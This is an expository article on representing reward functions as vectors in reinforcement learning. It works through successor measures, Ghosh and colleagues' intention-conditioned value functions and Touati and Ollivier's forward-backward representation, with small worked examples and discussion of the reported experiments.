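# Latent intention spaces: representing reward functions as points in a learned vector space

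## Rewards, policies and long-run state visits

A latent intention space is a vector space in which each point stands for a reward function, a rule that scores every situation an agent can get into. The agent learns the space by watching how its environment behaves, usually before anyone has given it a task. It can then represent a new task as a short list of numbers and derive its behaviour from that list instead of learning from scratch. The name comes from Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine, who wrote about latent intentions in 2023. An intention here means a reward function together with the behaviour that is optimal for it. Touati and Ollivier had already proved the main formal properties of such a space for their forward-backward representation in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021).

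Both constructions use the fact that the long-run return of any fixed policy is a linear function of the reward. Most of the difficulty of the subject arises because the return of the best policy is nonlinear in the reward.

### Tasks as reward functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. At each time step the environment is in some state s, such as the posture of a robot or the position on a game board, and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy, usually written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

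A reward function r assigns a number to each state, or to each state-action pair. Research on multi-task agents relies on the convention, stated in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), that a reward function defines a task. For example, fetching a cup and keeping off the carpet in the same room are two tasks that share the same physics and differ only in r.

Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets the rate: a reward t steps away has weight γ to the power t. At γ = 0.5 the next step counts half and the one after it a quarter. At γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps off still keeps about 37% of its weight. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy:

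V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a, whether or not the policy would choose it, and then follows the policy. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's from every state. An agent that knows an optimal policy's Q-function can act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q in each state.

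### Counting future visits

A value mixes up where a policy leads and what those places pay. The successor measure M keeps only the former. For a given policy, M(s, s′) is the expected discounted time that an agent starting in s will spend in s′:

M(s, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s′ | s₀ = s).

No reward appears in this formula. To bring one in, write out the expectation in the definition of value and gather up everything that multiplies r(s′):

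V(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ′ Pr(sₜ = s′ | s₀ = s) r(s′) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) r(s′).

In matrix notation, V = M r. If M is indexed by state-action pairs instead of states, the same argument gives Q = M r. For a fixed policy, doubling the reward therefore doubles the value, and the value of a sum of two rewards is the sum of their values.

In a simple example, an environment has two states, A and B, and offers no choice of actions. A always leads to B, B always leads back to itself, and γ = 0.5. An agent that starts in A spends one step there with weight 1, so M(A, A) = 1. It spends all later steps in B, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so M(A, B) = 1. An agent that starts in B stays there, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so M(B, B) = 2. If the reward is 3 at B and 0 at A, multiplying 3 by M(A, B) and M(B, B) gives a value of 3 for A and 6 for B.

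| Start | Discounted time in A | Discounted time in B | Value if r(A) = 0, r(B) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 6 |

If A now gets a penalty of 2, its value drops to 1 and B's stays at 6. Calculating these values doesn't require looking at the dynamics again.

Each row of M adds up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ), the total discounted time for any agent. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, prove that this total holds in general state spaces. They also point out that each column is the value function for a reward of 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere. The column for B, with entries 1 and 2, is the value function when that state is B. The value function for any other reward is a sum of the columns, each weighted by the reward at its state.

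If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and I is the identity matrix, then M = I + γPM, so M = (I − γP)⁻¹. An agent that does not know P can still learn M from experience. Each time it sees a transition from s to s′, it moves its estimate of row s slightly towards the sum of two vectors, one with a 1 in position s and 0 elsewhere, and the other equal to γ times its current estimate of row s′. This is temporal-difference learning, the standard method for learning values, applied to visits instead of rewards. When rewards are rare, an agent learns nothing about value until it finds one, but it can learn about M from every transition.

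Papers differ in whether they count the current state, which causes confusion. The example counts it, as Blier and colleagues do. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, and Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, start the count at the next state. Under their convention the two values would both be 6, since an agent in A reaches B at full weight. The linearity holds under both conventions.

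### Where linearity stops

Now give the agent a choice. In A it may stay, and collect A's reward again, or go to B, from which there is still no way out. An agent that always stays has discounted visits of 2 to A and 0 to B. An agent that goes at once has 1 and 1. If A pays x and B pays y, these two policies are worth 2x and x + y to an agent in A, and the optimal value is whichever is larger:

V*(A) = max(2x, x + y).

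Optimal value is not linear in the reward. A reward of 1 at A alone gives an optimal value of 2, and a reward of 1 at B alone gives 1. With both rewards, the optimal value is 2 rather than 3, because the agent cannot both stay at A and leave for B. Linearity also fails when the sign changes. If the reward is −1 at A and 0 at B, a linear rule would predict −2, but the agent leaves A, so the optimal value is −1.

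The same thing happens in any environment with finitely many states and actions. The value of each deterministic policy is a linear function of the reward, and the optimal value is the largest of these. Plotted over the space of rewards, the optimal value forms flat facets that meet in creases where the best policy changes. In this example the crease is the line x = y. *Successor Representation Active Inference* (2022) makes the same point using the Bellman equation, a recursion that sets the value of a state equal to its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The equation for optimal values contains a maximum over actions. Fixing the policy removes the maximum and leaves a linear equation.

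A successor measure's usefulness depends on the policy it describes, and the measure can differ a great deal from one policy to another. In a small maze example from Carvalho and colleagues, a state on the shortest path to the goal has a discounted occupancy of 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one. States off that path have an occupancy of zero under the optimal policy.

Carvalho and colleagues write in a footnote that, after an agent's reward changes, combining the old M with the new r typically gives a good first guess at the values, though not exactly the right ones until the policy has caught up. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) is more cautious, noting that the optimal policy changes with the reward and that the successor representation alone does not straightforwardly determine how.

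Which of the two is more accurate depends on how many decisions away the new reward is. If the agent has learned to stay in A and a reward of 3 then appears at B, its old M still gives B a value of 6. Going has a Q of 3 and staying a Q of 0, so the agent correctly goes. But suppose there are three rooms in a row, A, B and C, the old policy is to stay put in every room, and the reward appears in C. An agent in B will see that moving on is worthwhile. An agent in A will not, because its old M is based on a policy that would stay in B forever after a step there. Both of its actions have a Q of 0, although the walk to C is worth 1.5. The agent could find the way by correcting the policy in B, computing a new M and re-evaluating its actions, but in a longer corridor it would have to repeat this many times. That is ordinary planning, repeated for every new reward, which a learned task space is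 supposed to make unnecessary.

### From a table of states to continuous spaces

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced M for finite sets of states, under the name successor representation, to find good representations for learning values. Dayan argued that how far an agent should generalise from one state to another depends on how similar their successors are. Two squares on either side of a wall are close on the map, but an agent may need a long detour to get from one to the other, so what it learns about the first need not hold for the second. Dayan showed how temporal-difference learning could produce such representations and illustrated the result with a navigation task. M still needed a finite list of states and belonged to a single policy, and both were obstacles to using it for many tasks.

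*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) replaces Dayan's list of states with a set of features. It describes each transition by d features, φ, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted sums of these features under that policy, and Q is their inner product with w. With one feature for every possible transition, this is essentially Dayan's scheme. With a few well-chosen features, the representation is far smaller and works in continuous spaces. The paper gives the example of an animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty. Only w changes with the animal's needs, because the food and water stay in the same places.

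The weights w are already a simple kind of task vector, a point in a d-dimensional space that represents a reward function. However, somebody has to choose the features. Barreto and colleagues remark that the assumption r = φ·w is not restrictive, since one can always make the reward itself a feature, but this only helps with rewards known in advance.

They offered a partial remedy for the dependence on a single policy. The agent keeps a library of policies with their successor features. In each state, it scores every action under each policy for the new w and takes the action with the highest score. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, apart from a penalty for approximation errors. The resulting policy can still be poor if the library is poor. For example, if the library for the three rooms holds only the policy of staying put, the agent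 in A is no better off than before.

A library can hold only finitely many policies. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, replaced it with one function that takes the policy as an input, and they identified each policy by the task vector for which it is optimal. This works because every reward function has optimal policies, and every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives zero reward for the action the policy would choose and negative reward for all others. Schaul and colleagues (2015) had already trained networks that take a description of the task and output its optimal values directly. Such a description determines both the reward and the policy to follow, and Borsa and colleagues allowed the two to be specified separately. Their method still needed features supplied from outside. Touati and Ollivier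 saw this as its main limit, because a designer would have to supply infinitely many features to cover every possible goal state in a continuous space.

Blier and colleagues returned to states themselves and asked what M should be when there is a continuum of them. The table breaks down there, because the chance of landing on any exact point is normally zero, and an agent that waits for a reward at that point will wait for ever. Their answer is to count discounted time in regions rather than at points, which makes M(s, ·) a measure in the mathematical sense. They then learn its density m relative to the data distribution ρ, which is how often each state occurs in the training data. The value becomes an average over that data:

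V(s) = E[ m(s, s′) r(s′) ], with s′ drawn from ρ.

Computing this requires only a sample of stored states, without knowing ρ. Training avoids the vanishing reward because an agent in state s has reached the target s. Every step is therefore a success for one target, and the learning rule can include that success exactly instead of relying on a randomly drawn target to match the agent's position. The plain version of the formula is still imperfect because the agent's current state counts as a visit, which creates a spike that no smooth density can represent. Blier and colleagues therefore also give a version that adds the immediate reward separately.

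They also warn against learning the optimal value of reaching each target state and then adding these values to evaluate a reward spread over several states. In the two-state world with a choice, this gives 2 for A plus 1 for B. The sum of 3 is wrong because each number comes from a different policy.

By early 2021, researchers could evaluate one policy on any reward, even in continuous spaces, and could index a family of policies by task vectors if someone supplied the features. Touati and Ollivier wanted a compact representation, learned without any rewards, that would give the optimal policy for any reward specified later with hardly any computation. In principle, one could list all rewards up to some precision and learn every optimal policy in advance, as Touati and colleagues observed in 2023, but with a hundred states and ten possible reward levels for each, the list would have 10¹⁰⁰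 entries.

A vector with far fewer dimensions than there are states cannot fully record an arbitrary reward function, but it may not need to. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, note that distinct rewards may lead to indistinguishable behaviour. In the two-state world, for example, the best move is the same for every reward that is higher at B than at A. The vector has to preserve which side of each crease a reward lies on, but it can lose much of the other information. The question is whether one vector can represent a reward function well enough to select the right behaviour.

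## How a representation of outcomes also represents rewards

Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, found a candidate for such a vector while working on a different problem. They wanted agents to learn from footage of other agents, such as people doing chores or playing computer games. Footage shows how one situation leads to another, but it doesn't include rewards or a record of actions, and the agent shown often has a different body from the learner's. Methods that learn values normally need both rewards and actions, so Ghosh and colleagues replaced rewards with outcomes, meaning states the agent may reach later, and actions with intentions. Their model predicts which outcomes would follow if an agent in a given state pursued a given intention.

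### One successor measure for each intention

They named this prediction the intention-conditioned value function and wrote it V(s, s₊, z), where s is the current state, s₊ is an outcome and z is an intention with reward function r_z. It is the successor measure M(s, s₊) of a policy that is optimal for r_z, so each intention has its own successor measure. If the agent's run ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, (1 − γ)V is the probability that it ends in s₊. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026) use the same function in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* but avoid the name, because it is a value function only when a single state gives reward.

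In the two-state world, an agent in A can stay or leave for B. An agent that intends to reach B leaves at once, and one that intends to be in A stays. So V(A, B, z) is 1 for the first intention and 0 for the second. The outcome can differ from the agent's goal. For example, V(A, A, z) is 1 for the agent that intends to reach B, because it starts in A.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the function with Locked Doors, a small grid of rooms in which they can calculate it exactly, without learning. They fix a start and a goal and plot V over all outcomes, which shows the squares the agent passes on its way. Then they set the outcome equal to the goal and vary the start to map how close each square is to success. They do this for four goals.

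V is a successor measure, so weighting its visits by a reward r gives a return, even if the agent is pursuing a different reward. Vᵣ(s, z) denotes the expected return, measured by r, of an agent that starts in s and pursues z.

### The vector of a reward

With finitely many states, the successor measure for an intention z is a matrix M_z, and V(s, s₊, z) is one of its entries. Multiplying M_z from the left by a vector with a 1 in position s, and from the right by a vector with a 1 in position s₊, picks out that entry. Ghosh and colleagues keep this structure and make all three factors learnable:

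V(s, s₊, z) ≈ φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊).

Here φ(s) is a list of d numbers that describes where the agent is, ψ(s₊) is a list of d numbers that describes the outcome, and T(z) is a d × d matrix that depends on the intention. Neural networks compute all three.

The vector for a reward follows in three lines:

Vᵣ(s, z) = Σ r(s₊) V(s, s₊, z)
≈ Σ r(s₊) φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)
= φ(s)ᵀ T(z) [ Σ r(s₊) ψ(s₊) ].

The second line puts in the factorisation. In the third, φ(s)ᵀ T(z) moves outside the sum because it is the same for every outcome. What remains in the brackets depends on the reward and on nothing else, neither the start nor the intention. Ghosh and colleagues call it ψ(r):

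ψ(r) = Σ r(s) ψ(s).

So a network that has learned to describe outcomes can also describe rewards, although nobody showed it any during training.

Take three outcomes with ψ(A) = (1, 0), ψ(B) = (0, 1) and ψ(C) = (1, 1), and a reward of 2 at A, 0 at B and 1 at C. Its task vector is

2·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1).

Suppose that φ(s)ᵀ T(z) is (0.75, 0.25) for the agent's current state and intention. The model then predicts a discounted time of 0.75 in A, 0.25 in B and 1 in C. Multiplying each time by that outcome's reward and adding the results gives 2 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 = 2.5. The inner product of (0.75, 0.25) with the reward's vector (3, 1) is also 2.5, and it no longer requires going through the outcomes. This saves little computation with three outcomes but a lot with a million. However, because ψ(C) is the sum of ψ(A) and ψ(B), the model must always predict as much time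 in C as in A and B together, even when that is false. It also can't distinguish the reward (2, 0, 1) from (3, 1, 0), which has the same vector.

A reward of 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere maps to that state's outcome vector. The task of reaching C is therefore the point (1, 1), and goals are in the same space as every other reward, the space of latent intentions. The model is closely related to Touati and Ollivier's two-factor model. Stojanovic and Proutiere point out that multiplying φ(s)ᵀ by T(z) gives a model of that form, with ψ as the factor for outcomes.

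The sum for ψ(r) counts every state once, but a dataset contains some states far more often than others. Averaging r(s)ψ(s) over stored states therefore gives common states too much weight, and the correction is to divide each term by the data distribution ρ(s). In Touati and Ollivier's model, the factors already approximate visits relative to ρ, so the plain average is right. Stojanovic and Proutiere derive the correction for their own version of the model but omit it in practice.

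The derivation depends on the model being linear in ψ(s₊). Ghosh and colleagues also tried a general network that takes φ(s), the outcome and the intention as inputs, without this linearity. It approximated V better, but its φ was less useful for later control. *ViVa* (Dashora, Ghosh and Levine, 2025) switched to a single general network because it produced better value functions. It only needed the value of reaching a goal, for which an image of the goal is enough. For a reward spread over many states, such a network has no ψ(r), so one would have to query it for each outcome separately.

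### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Ghosh and colleagues prove that errors in the model carry over to values in a controlled way. Let Z be the set of intentions to be modelled. Suppose that for every z in Z the squared errors of the factorised model, added up over all pairs of states and outcomes, come to at most ε. Proposition 1 then holds that for every reward r and every z in Z there is a vector θ such that

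Σₛ ( Vᵣ(s, z) − φ(s)ᵀ θ )² ≤ ε Σ r(s₊)².

The proof sets θ = T(z)ψ(r). The error in the value of s is then the sum of the model's errors for the individual outcomes, each multiplied by the reward for that outcome. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of this sum. The bound grows with the reward, from ε for a reward of 1 at one state to 1,000ε for a reward of 1 at each of a thousand states, though in practice some of the errors may cancel.

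Proposition 1 holds for any reward, but only for the behaviours of intentions z in Z. Suppose Z contains only the intentions of reaching particular places in a room, and the shortest way to the cup leads across the carpet. Suppose also that the reward is positive for reaching the cup and negative for every step on the carpet. Proposition 1 covers the value of walking straight across under this reward, but it covers the value of going round only if that is the best way to reach another place that is a goal in Z. According to the paper's introduction, perfectly optimised features can represent optimal value functions for any reward. This follows from the proposition only if, for every reward, Z includes an intention whose behaviour is optimal for that reward.

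The proposition also does not provide a method for finding the optimal behaviour. It assumes the model is already accurate and concludes that φ is a good basis for values. It does not show that training on footage produces an accurate model.

### Learning from transitions without actions

The training data are sequences of observations. If the sequences also recorded actions, and the agent that produced them always pursued intention z, learning V would be ordinary temporal-difference learning of a successor measure. In real footage, the intention is unknown and changes from one moment to the next. Ghosh and colleagues therefore consider many intentions for each observed transition and ask whether an agent with each intention might have made it.

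1. Draw a transition from s to s′, an outcome s₊ and a goal state g from the data. The intention is to reach g, so r_z is 1 at g and 0 elsewhere, and z = ψ(g).
2. Compute the advantage A = r_z(s) + γV(s′, g, z) − V(s, g, z), which compares how promising the situation looks after the transition with how promising it looked before.
3. Form the target 1(s = s₊) + γV(s′, s₊, z), where 1(s = s₊) equals 1 if s is the outcome and 0 otherwise, using a slowly updated copy of the networks for the V on the right.
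4. Move V(s, s₊, z) towards the target. The squared error has weight α if A is zero or positive and 1 − α if A is negative.

Suppose an agent's goal is to reach C and stay there in a row of three rooms, A, B and C, with γ = 0.5. The values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 2. Moving from B to C has an advantage of 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, as any optimal step does once the values are correct. Staying in B has an advantage of 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5. With α = 0.9, the setting in all the experiments, the first transition gets nine times the weight of the second.

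In step 3, called bootstrapping, the model uses one prediction to correct another. Suppose the sampled outcome is B, and the footage shows a move from A to B. An agent on its way to C passes through B once, so V(B, B, z) is 1, and the target for V(A, B, z) is 0.5. A transition therefore informs the model's predictions about places on the route as well as about the goal.

The unequal weighting comes from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021). They wanted to learn good values from a fixed dataset without estimating the values of actions that the dataset does not contain. An ordinary squared error fits the average of the targets, so it describes the average behaviour in the data. Weighting the errors by their sign gives a statistic called an expectile, which moves from the mean at α = 0.5 towards the maximum as α approaches 1. Ghosh and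 colleagues weight by the sign of the advantage, and state that their version inherits the convergence guarantee as α approaches 1.

α = 0.9 falls somewhat short of the limit. If half of the transitions out of a state fit the intention, they receive 90% of the weight. If only one in ten fits, the fitting transitions receive exactly half, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The model then learns an even blend of the intended behaviour and whatever else people did in the footage. This affects rare skills most. A higher α would separate them more clearly from other behaviour, but the model would rely on fewer examples.

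Environments that involve chance pose a further problem. The correct advantage averages over all the states an action might lead to, which requires knowing the action. Ghosh and colleagues use only the state that followed. Their estimate is unbiased if the environment is deterministic, but otherwise a lucky outcome can look like the result of a good action. For example, if a door opens one time in ten whatever the agent does, the transitions in which it opens have a positive advantage for an agent trying to get through. By the arithmetic above, those transitions receive half of the weight, so the model treats a 10% chance as if it were 50%. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this optimism bias, report that it was not a major problem in their experiments, and point to more complicated methods that correct it. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to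 Optimize All Rewards?*, tested the method in a stochastic maze with teleporters. Its 29% success rate was the highest of seven methods, although a separate algorithm that had access to the actions learned the policy.

### Only goals in training

The algorithm allows any set of intentions, but Ghosh and colleagues trained it only on goal-reaching in all their experiments. The only inputs to the matrix T(z) were therefore the outcome vectors of single states. In the example with three outcomes, these are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The reward (2, 0, 1) has the vector (3, 1), which T was not trained on.

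This affects the two uses of a task vector differently. As ψ(r), on the right of the formula, (3, 1) is safe to use because it is a weighted sum of vectors the model has learned, and it gives the value of the reward under any goal-reaching behaviour. As the input z, it is supposed to select the optimal behaviour for the reward, but the output of T is then an extrapolation. A penalty requires further extrapolation. A reward of −1 at A has the vector (−1, 0), opposite to the task of reaching A, and no goal in the training data involves avoiding anything. The network may still give a sensible answer at such points, but neither Proposition 1 nor the training gives a reason to expect it.

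Stojanovic and Proutiere argue that restricting the method to goal states effectively reduces it to goal-reaching. They train a similar model, also without actions, on more general vectors, some of which are outcome vectors of states and others random directions. The advantage test requires a reward, which a random vector lacks, so they construct one as a weighted sum of the components of the outcome representation. They tried this in a maze of 104 squares with 24-dimensional vectors and a reward that had both positive and negative regions. Compared by eye, pictures of the learned values showed the main structure of the exact ones, but the model estimated one finer quantity poorly, the reward an agent collects on its way to a subgoal. Still, the experiment shows that the factorisation does not require training only on goals.

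### What the 2023 experiments measured

Ghosh and colleagues wanted to give a later learner a head start. After training on footage, they discarded T and ψ and copied φ into the value network of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then trained that network on a smaller dataset with actions and rewards. Freezing φ often made the value estimates diverge, so they let φ change but added a penalty to keep it close to its pretrained version.

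They tested this first in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a corner of a maze. They removed the actions and rewards from a million frames for the first stage and supplied 250,000 labelled transitions for the second. The table gives the final scores, averaged over five runs, for two sizes of maze and two ways of collecting data. RLV is an older method that learns to guess the missing actions and then treats the footage as ordinary data. The last row gives the scores from training with the true labels for all the footage.

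| Preparation | Medium, diverse | Medium, play | Large, diverse | Large, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| RLV | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| True labels | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Learning from footage clearly helped. Ghosh and colleagues write that the method performed best in all four settings, but RLV matched it in two and scored 0.01 higher in a third. Guessing actions is easy here because the footage shows the same robot that is learning. They also trained a version that models only the behaviour in the data, without any intentions. It did worse in the large mazes and no worse in the medium ones, which they attribute to the longer planning that large mazes require. In the large maze with diverse data, the score rose from 0.02 with 4 dimensions to 0.20 with 32 and 0.32 with 256, but using 2,048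 brought no further gain.

The experiment closest to a test of Proposition 1 fitted values for ten random goals in the same domain as a linear function of a frozen φ. φ did modestly better than three other kinds of features. Its average error was 11.9, compared with 12.9 to 13.8 for the others, with an uncertainty of about 1 on each figure. It gave the right direction of increasing value 74% of the time, compared with 63% to 70%. φ recorded the robot's position to within 2%, its joint angles to within 15% and its joint velocities to within 40%, so it mostly kept the information that matters for getting around a maze.

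A harder test used XMagical, a benchmark in which an agent seen from above sweeps three blocks into a zone. The learner controlled a gripper and had only 10,000 labelled transitions. The footage showed either the same gripper or agents shaped like short, medium and long sticks. Several methods learned something useful from footage of the gripper. When all the footage came from other bodies, only the intention-based features led to good performance, and RLV failed completely because the actions it had learned to guess did not apply. Ghosh and colleagues published these results as curves without exact scores, on an axis marked up to 40% success, so the performance was good only relative to the other methods.

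The last experiment used about 90 minutes of YouTube video for each of four Atari games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest and Q*bert). The videos had shifted colours, logos and text overlays, and in one case the screen had been filmed with a phone. The learner then received 100,000 labelled frames, about half an hour of play. The features learned from the videos improved its results by a large margin in three of the four games. They also made it easier to predict the actions of an agent trained on a hundred times more data. The learned V itself was imprecise about neighbouring situations but better at long-range connections.

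These results are evidence about φ. They show that modelling many intentions teaches a network which aspects of a state matter for control, and that this holds despite a change of body and poor video. None of the experiments computes ψ(r) for a reward spread over several states, puts it into T and checks whether the resulting behaviour is good. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues doesn't test this either, even though it gives the agent new rewards without further training. They find each task's vector by fitting the reward as a weighted sum of the components of φ(s), then use a policy trained for rewards of that form, so they don't use ψ.

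## Using the embedded reward to select its own optimal policy

Touati and Ollivier's 2021 forward-backward representation already included the step that these experiments leave out, using a reward's vector as the input that selects a policy. If the representation is exact, that policy is optimal for the reward. An agent given a new task computes one vector and starts acting, without planning or further training.

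### Two conditions

The representation has two learned functions. The backward map B turns an outcome s₊ into d numbers, much as ψ does in the intention-conditioned model. The forward map F takes a state s, an action a and a task vector z, and also returns d numbers. Touati and Ollivier let an outcome be a state together with an action, but states alone are enough when the reward depends only on states. Each point z in the task space has its own policy π_z, with successor measure M_z. Two conditions must hold for every z:

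1. In each state s, π_z takes the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)ᵀz.
2. F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊) = M_z(s, a, s₊) / ρ(s₊) for all s, a and s₊.

The first condition defines how the agent acts when given a task vector. The second makes the two maps a model of which states that behaviour reaches. The model gives visits relative to the data distribution, so a value of 3 means the discounted time in s₊ is three times that state's share of the data.

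The definition is circular, because π_z depends on F and F has to describe the consequences of following π_z. Neither condition involves a reward, so an agent can work towards both before it has a task.

### Why the selected policy is optimal

For a reward r, let the task vector be the average of B over the data, weighted by reward:

z_r = E_ρ[ r(s) B(s) ].

If both conditions hold exactly, then for every bounded reward r, the policy π_z with z = z_r is optimal and its Q-function is F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r (Touati and Ollivier, Theorem 2). The proof takes five steps when there are finitely many states.

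1. Take any z. For a fixed policy the return is linear in the reward, so the Q-function of π_z is Σ M_z(s, a, s₊) r(s₊), summed over outcomes.
2. By the second condition, M_z(s, a, s₊) equals F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊)ρ(s₊). F does not depend on the outcome and can move outside the sum. What remains inside is Σ r(s₊)B(s₊)ρ(s₊), which is z_r. The Q-function of π_z for r is therefore F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r.
3. This holds for every z, including z_r itself. The policy at z_r has the Q-function F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r.
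4. By the first condition, the same policy always takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r. It is greedy with respect to its own Q-function.
5. A policy with this property satisfies the Bellman equation for optimal values, because the value of the action it takes is already the maximum over all actions. It is therefore optimal for r.

The vector z_r appears twice in the result. As an input to F it selects a policy, and in the inner product it represents the reward used to evaluate that policy. Because these uses are separate, step 2 can also give the value of any other policy π_z on the same reward, which is never higher than the value at z_r. Touati and Ollivier suggest a fallback based on this, though they did not need it in their experiments. If z_r lies far from the vectors F was trained on, the agent can apply Barreto and colleagues' library method to a limited set of more familiar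 policies.

The two-state world is small enough to solve exactly. We label the states 1 and 2 because B now names a map. An agent in state 1 can stay or move to state 2, an agent in state 2 can't leave, and γ = 0.5. We assume that each state makes up half of the data, and set B(1) = (1, 0) and B(2) = (0, 1). A reward of x in state 1 and y in state 2 then has the vector (x/2, y/2). F must list the discounted visits to the two states, each divided by one half.

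| Task vector | F(1, stay, z) | F(1, go, z) | Action in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component larger | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | Stay |
| Second component larger | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | Go |

The entry (3, 1) belongs to an agent that stays for one step and then returns to its policy of going. This agent spends 1.5 discounted steps in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. If the reward is 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, the task vector is (0.5, 1.5). Staying then scores 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 3 and going scores 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 4, so the agent goes. If the only reward is a penalty of 1 in state 1, the task vector is (−0.5, 0). Going scores −1 and staying scores −1.5, so the agent goes again. In both cases the agent picks the right action, and that action's score equals the true optimal value.

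The vector is a linear function of the reward, but the optimal value is not. The nonlinearity comes entirely from F, which jumps from (4, 0) to (3, 1) when the second component overtakes the first. The optimal value does not jump, because both values of F give the same score when the components are equal. Touati and Ollivier make the general point that a tiny change in reward changes the optimal return only slightly but can send the agent somewhere else entirely.

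This solution uses one component of B for each state. Touati and Ollivier use the same approach to prove that exact representations exist in finite environments. A smaller d gives an approximation, and they show that the loss of return is at most proportional to the error in the model.

### Training the two maps

Training takes the first condition as the definition of π_z and tries to satisfy the second. Each update has five steps.

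1. Draw a transition from the data, consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Independently, draw an outcome s₊ from the data and a random task vector z.
2. Choose the action a′ that π_z would take in s′.
3. Compare F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊) with γF̄(s′, a′, z)ᵀB̄(s₊), where F̄ and B̄ are target networks, meaning slowly updated copies of F and B.
4. Adjust F and B to reduce the loss below, together with a term that keeps the components of B orthonormal.
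5. Move the target networks a little towards the current ones.

The loss is

½ E[ ( F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊) − γF̄(s′, a′, z)ᵀB̄(s₊) )² ] − E[ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s) ].

The first term encourages consistency over time. Apart from the visit happening now, the predicted time in s₊ should equal γ times the prediction one step later. The second term accounts for the visit happening now by raising the predicted time in the current state. Without it, setting F and B to zero everywhere would minimize the loss.

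Zheng and colleagues derive this loss, up to a constant factor, from ordinary regression. Suppose one could fit FᵀB to M_z/ρ by least squares. Since M_z is unknown, replace it with its Bellman equation, which gives the target

1(s₊ = s)/ρ(s₊) + γF̄(s′, a′, z)ᵀB̄(s₊).

The first part of this target is zero unless the random outcome is the current state. As in Blier and colleagues' learning rule, training does not have to wait for such a match. Expanding the square multiplies the first part by FᵀB. The average of this product over outcomes is exactly F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s), which gives the second term of the loss. Apart from the two terms of the loss, the expansion does not involve the networks being trained.

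The data can come from any behaviour. F takes the recorded action as an input and assumes π_z is followed only from the next state, so one transition can help train the model for every policy. Using the action as an input also avoids the intention-conditioned model's optimism bias in random environments, because the squared error fits the average over lucky and unlucky results. However, the forward-backward model has to evaluate the action a′, which the data may not contain in that state. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem with the weighting from implicit Q-learning.

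Touati and Ollivier drew 128 transitions, 128 outcomes and 128 task vectors for each update, and compared every transition with every outcome, for a total of 16,384 pairs. They warn that most such pairs are unrelated in a large environment, so the estimates could become noisy, though this was not a problem in their tests. They also replaced the single highest-scoring a′ with a probability for each action, because taking the maximum made training unstable. An action that scored 200 points higher than another got about 2.7 times its probability.

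**Sampling task vectors.** Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the best behaviour, so only the direction of z matters for the policy. Touati and Ollivier drew a random direction and a heavy-tailed random length, then squeezed the resulting vector into a bounded region before passing it to F. Touati and colleagues simplified this in 2023. They drew half of their vectors at random from a sphere of radius √d and set the other half to B(s), which represents the task of reaching state s, for states drawn from the data. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same sphere as the usual choice and explains that the extra goal vectors are meant to devote more of the model's capacity to reaching goals.

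Touati and Ollivier call this phase reward-free because nobody supplies a reward. Di Ventura and colleagues prefer "pseudo reward-free" because every sampled vector z represents a training task. The second term is more informative, since the distribution of z determines which behaviours the model is trained on. Choosing that distribution means choosing tasks, even if nobody writes down a reward function.

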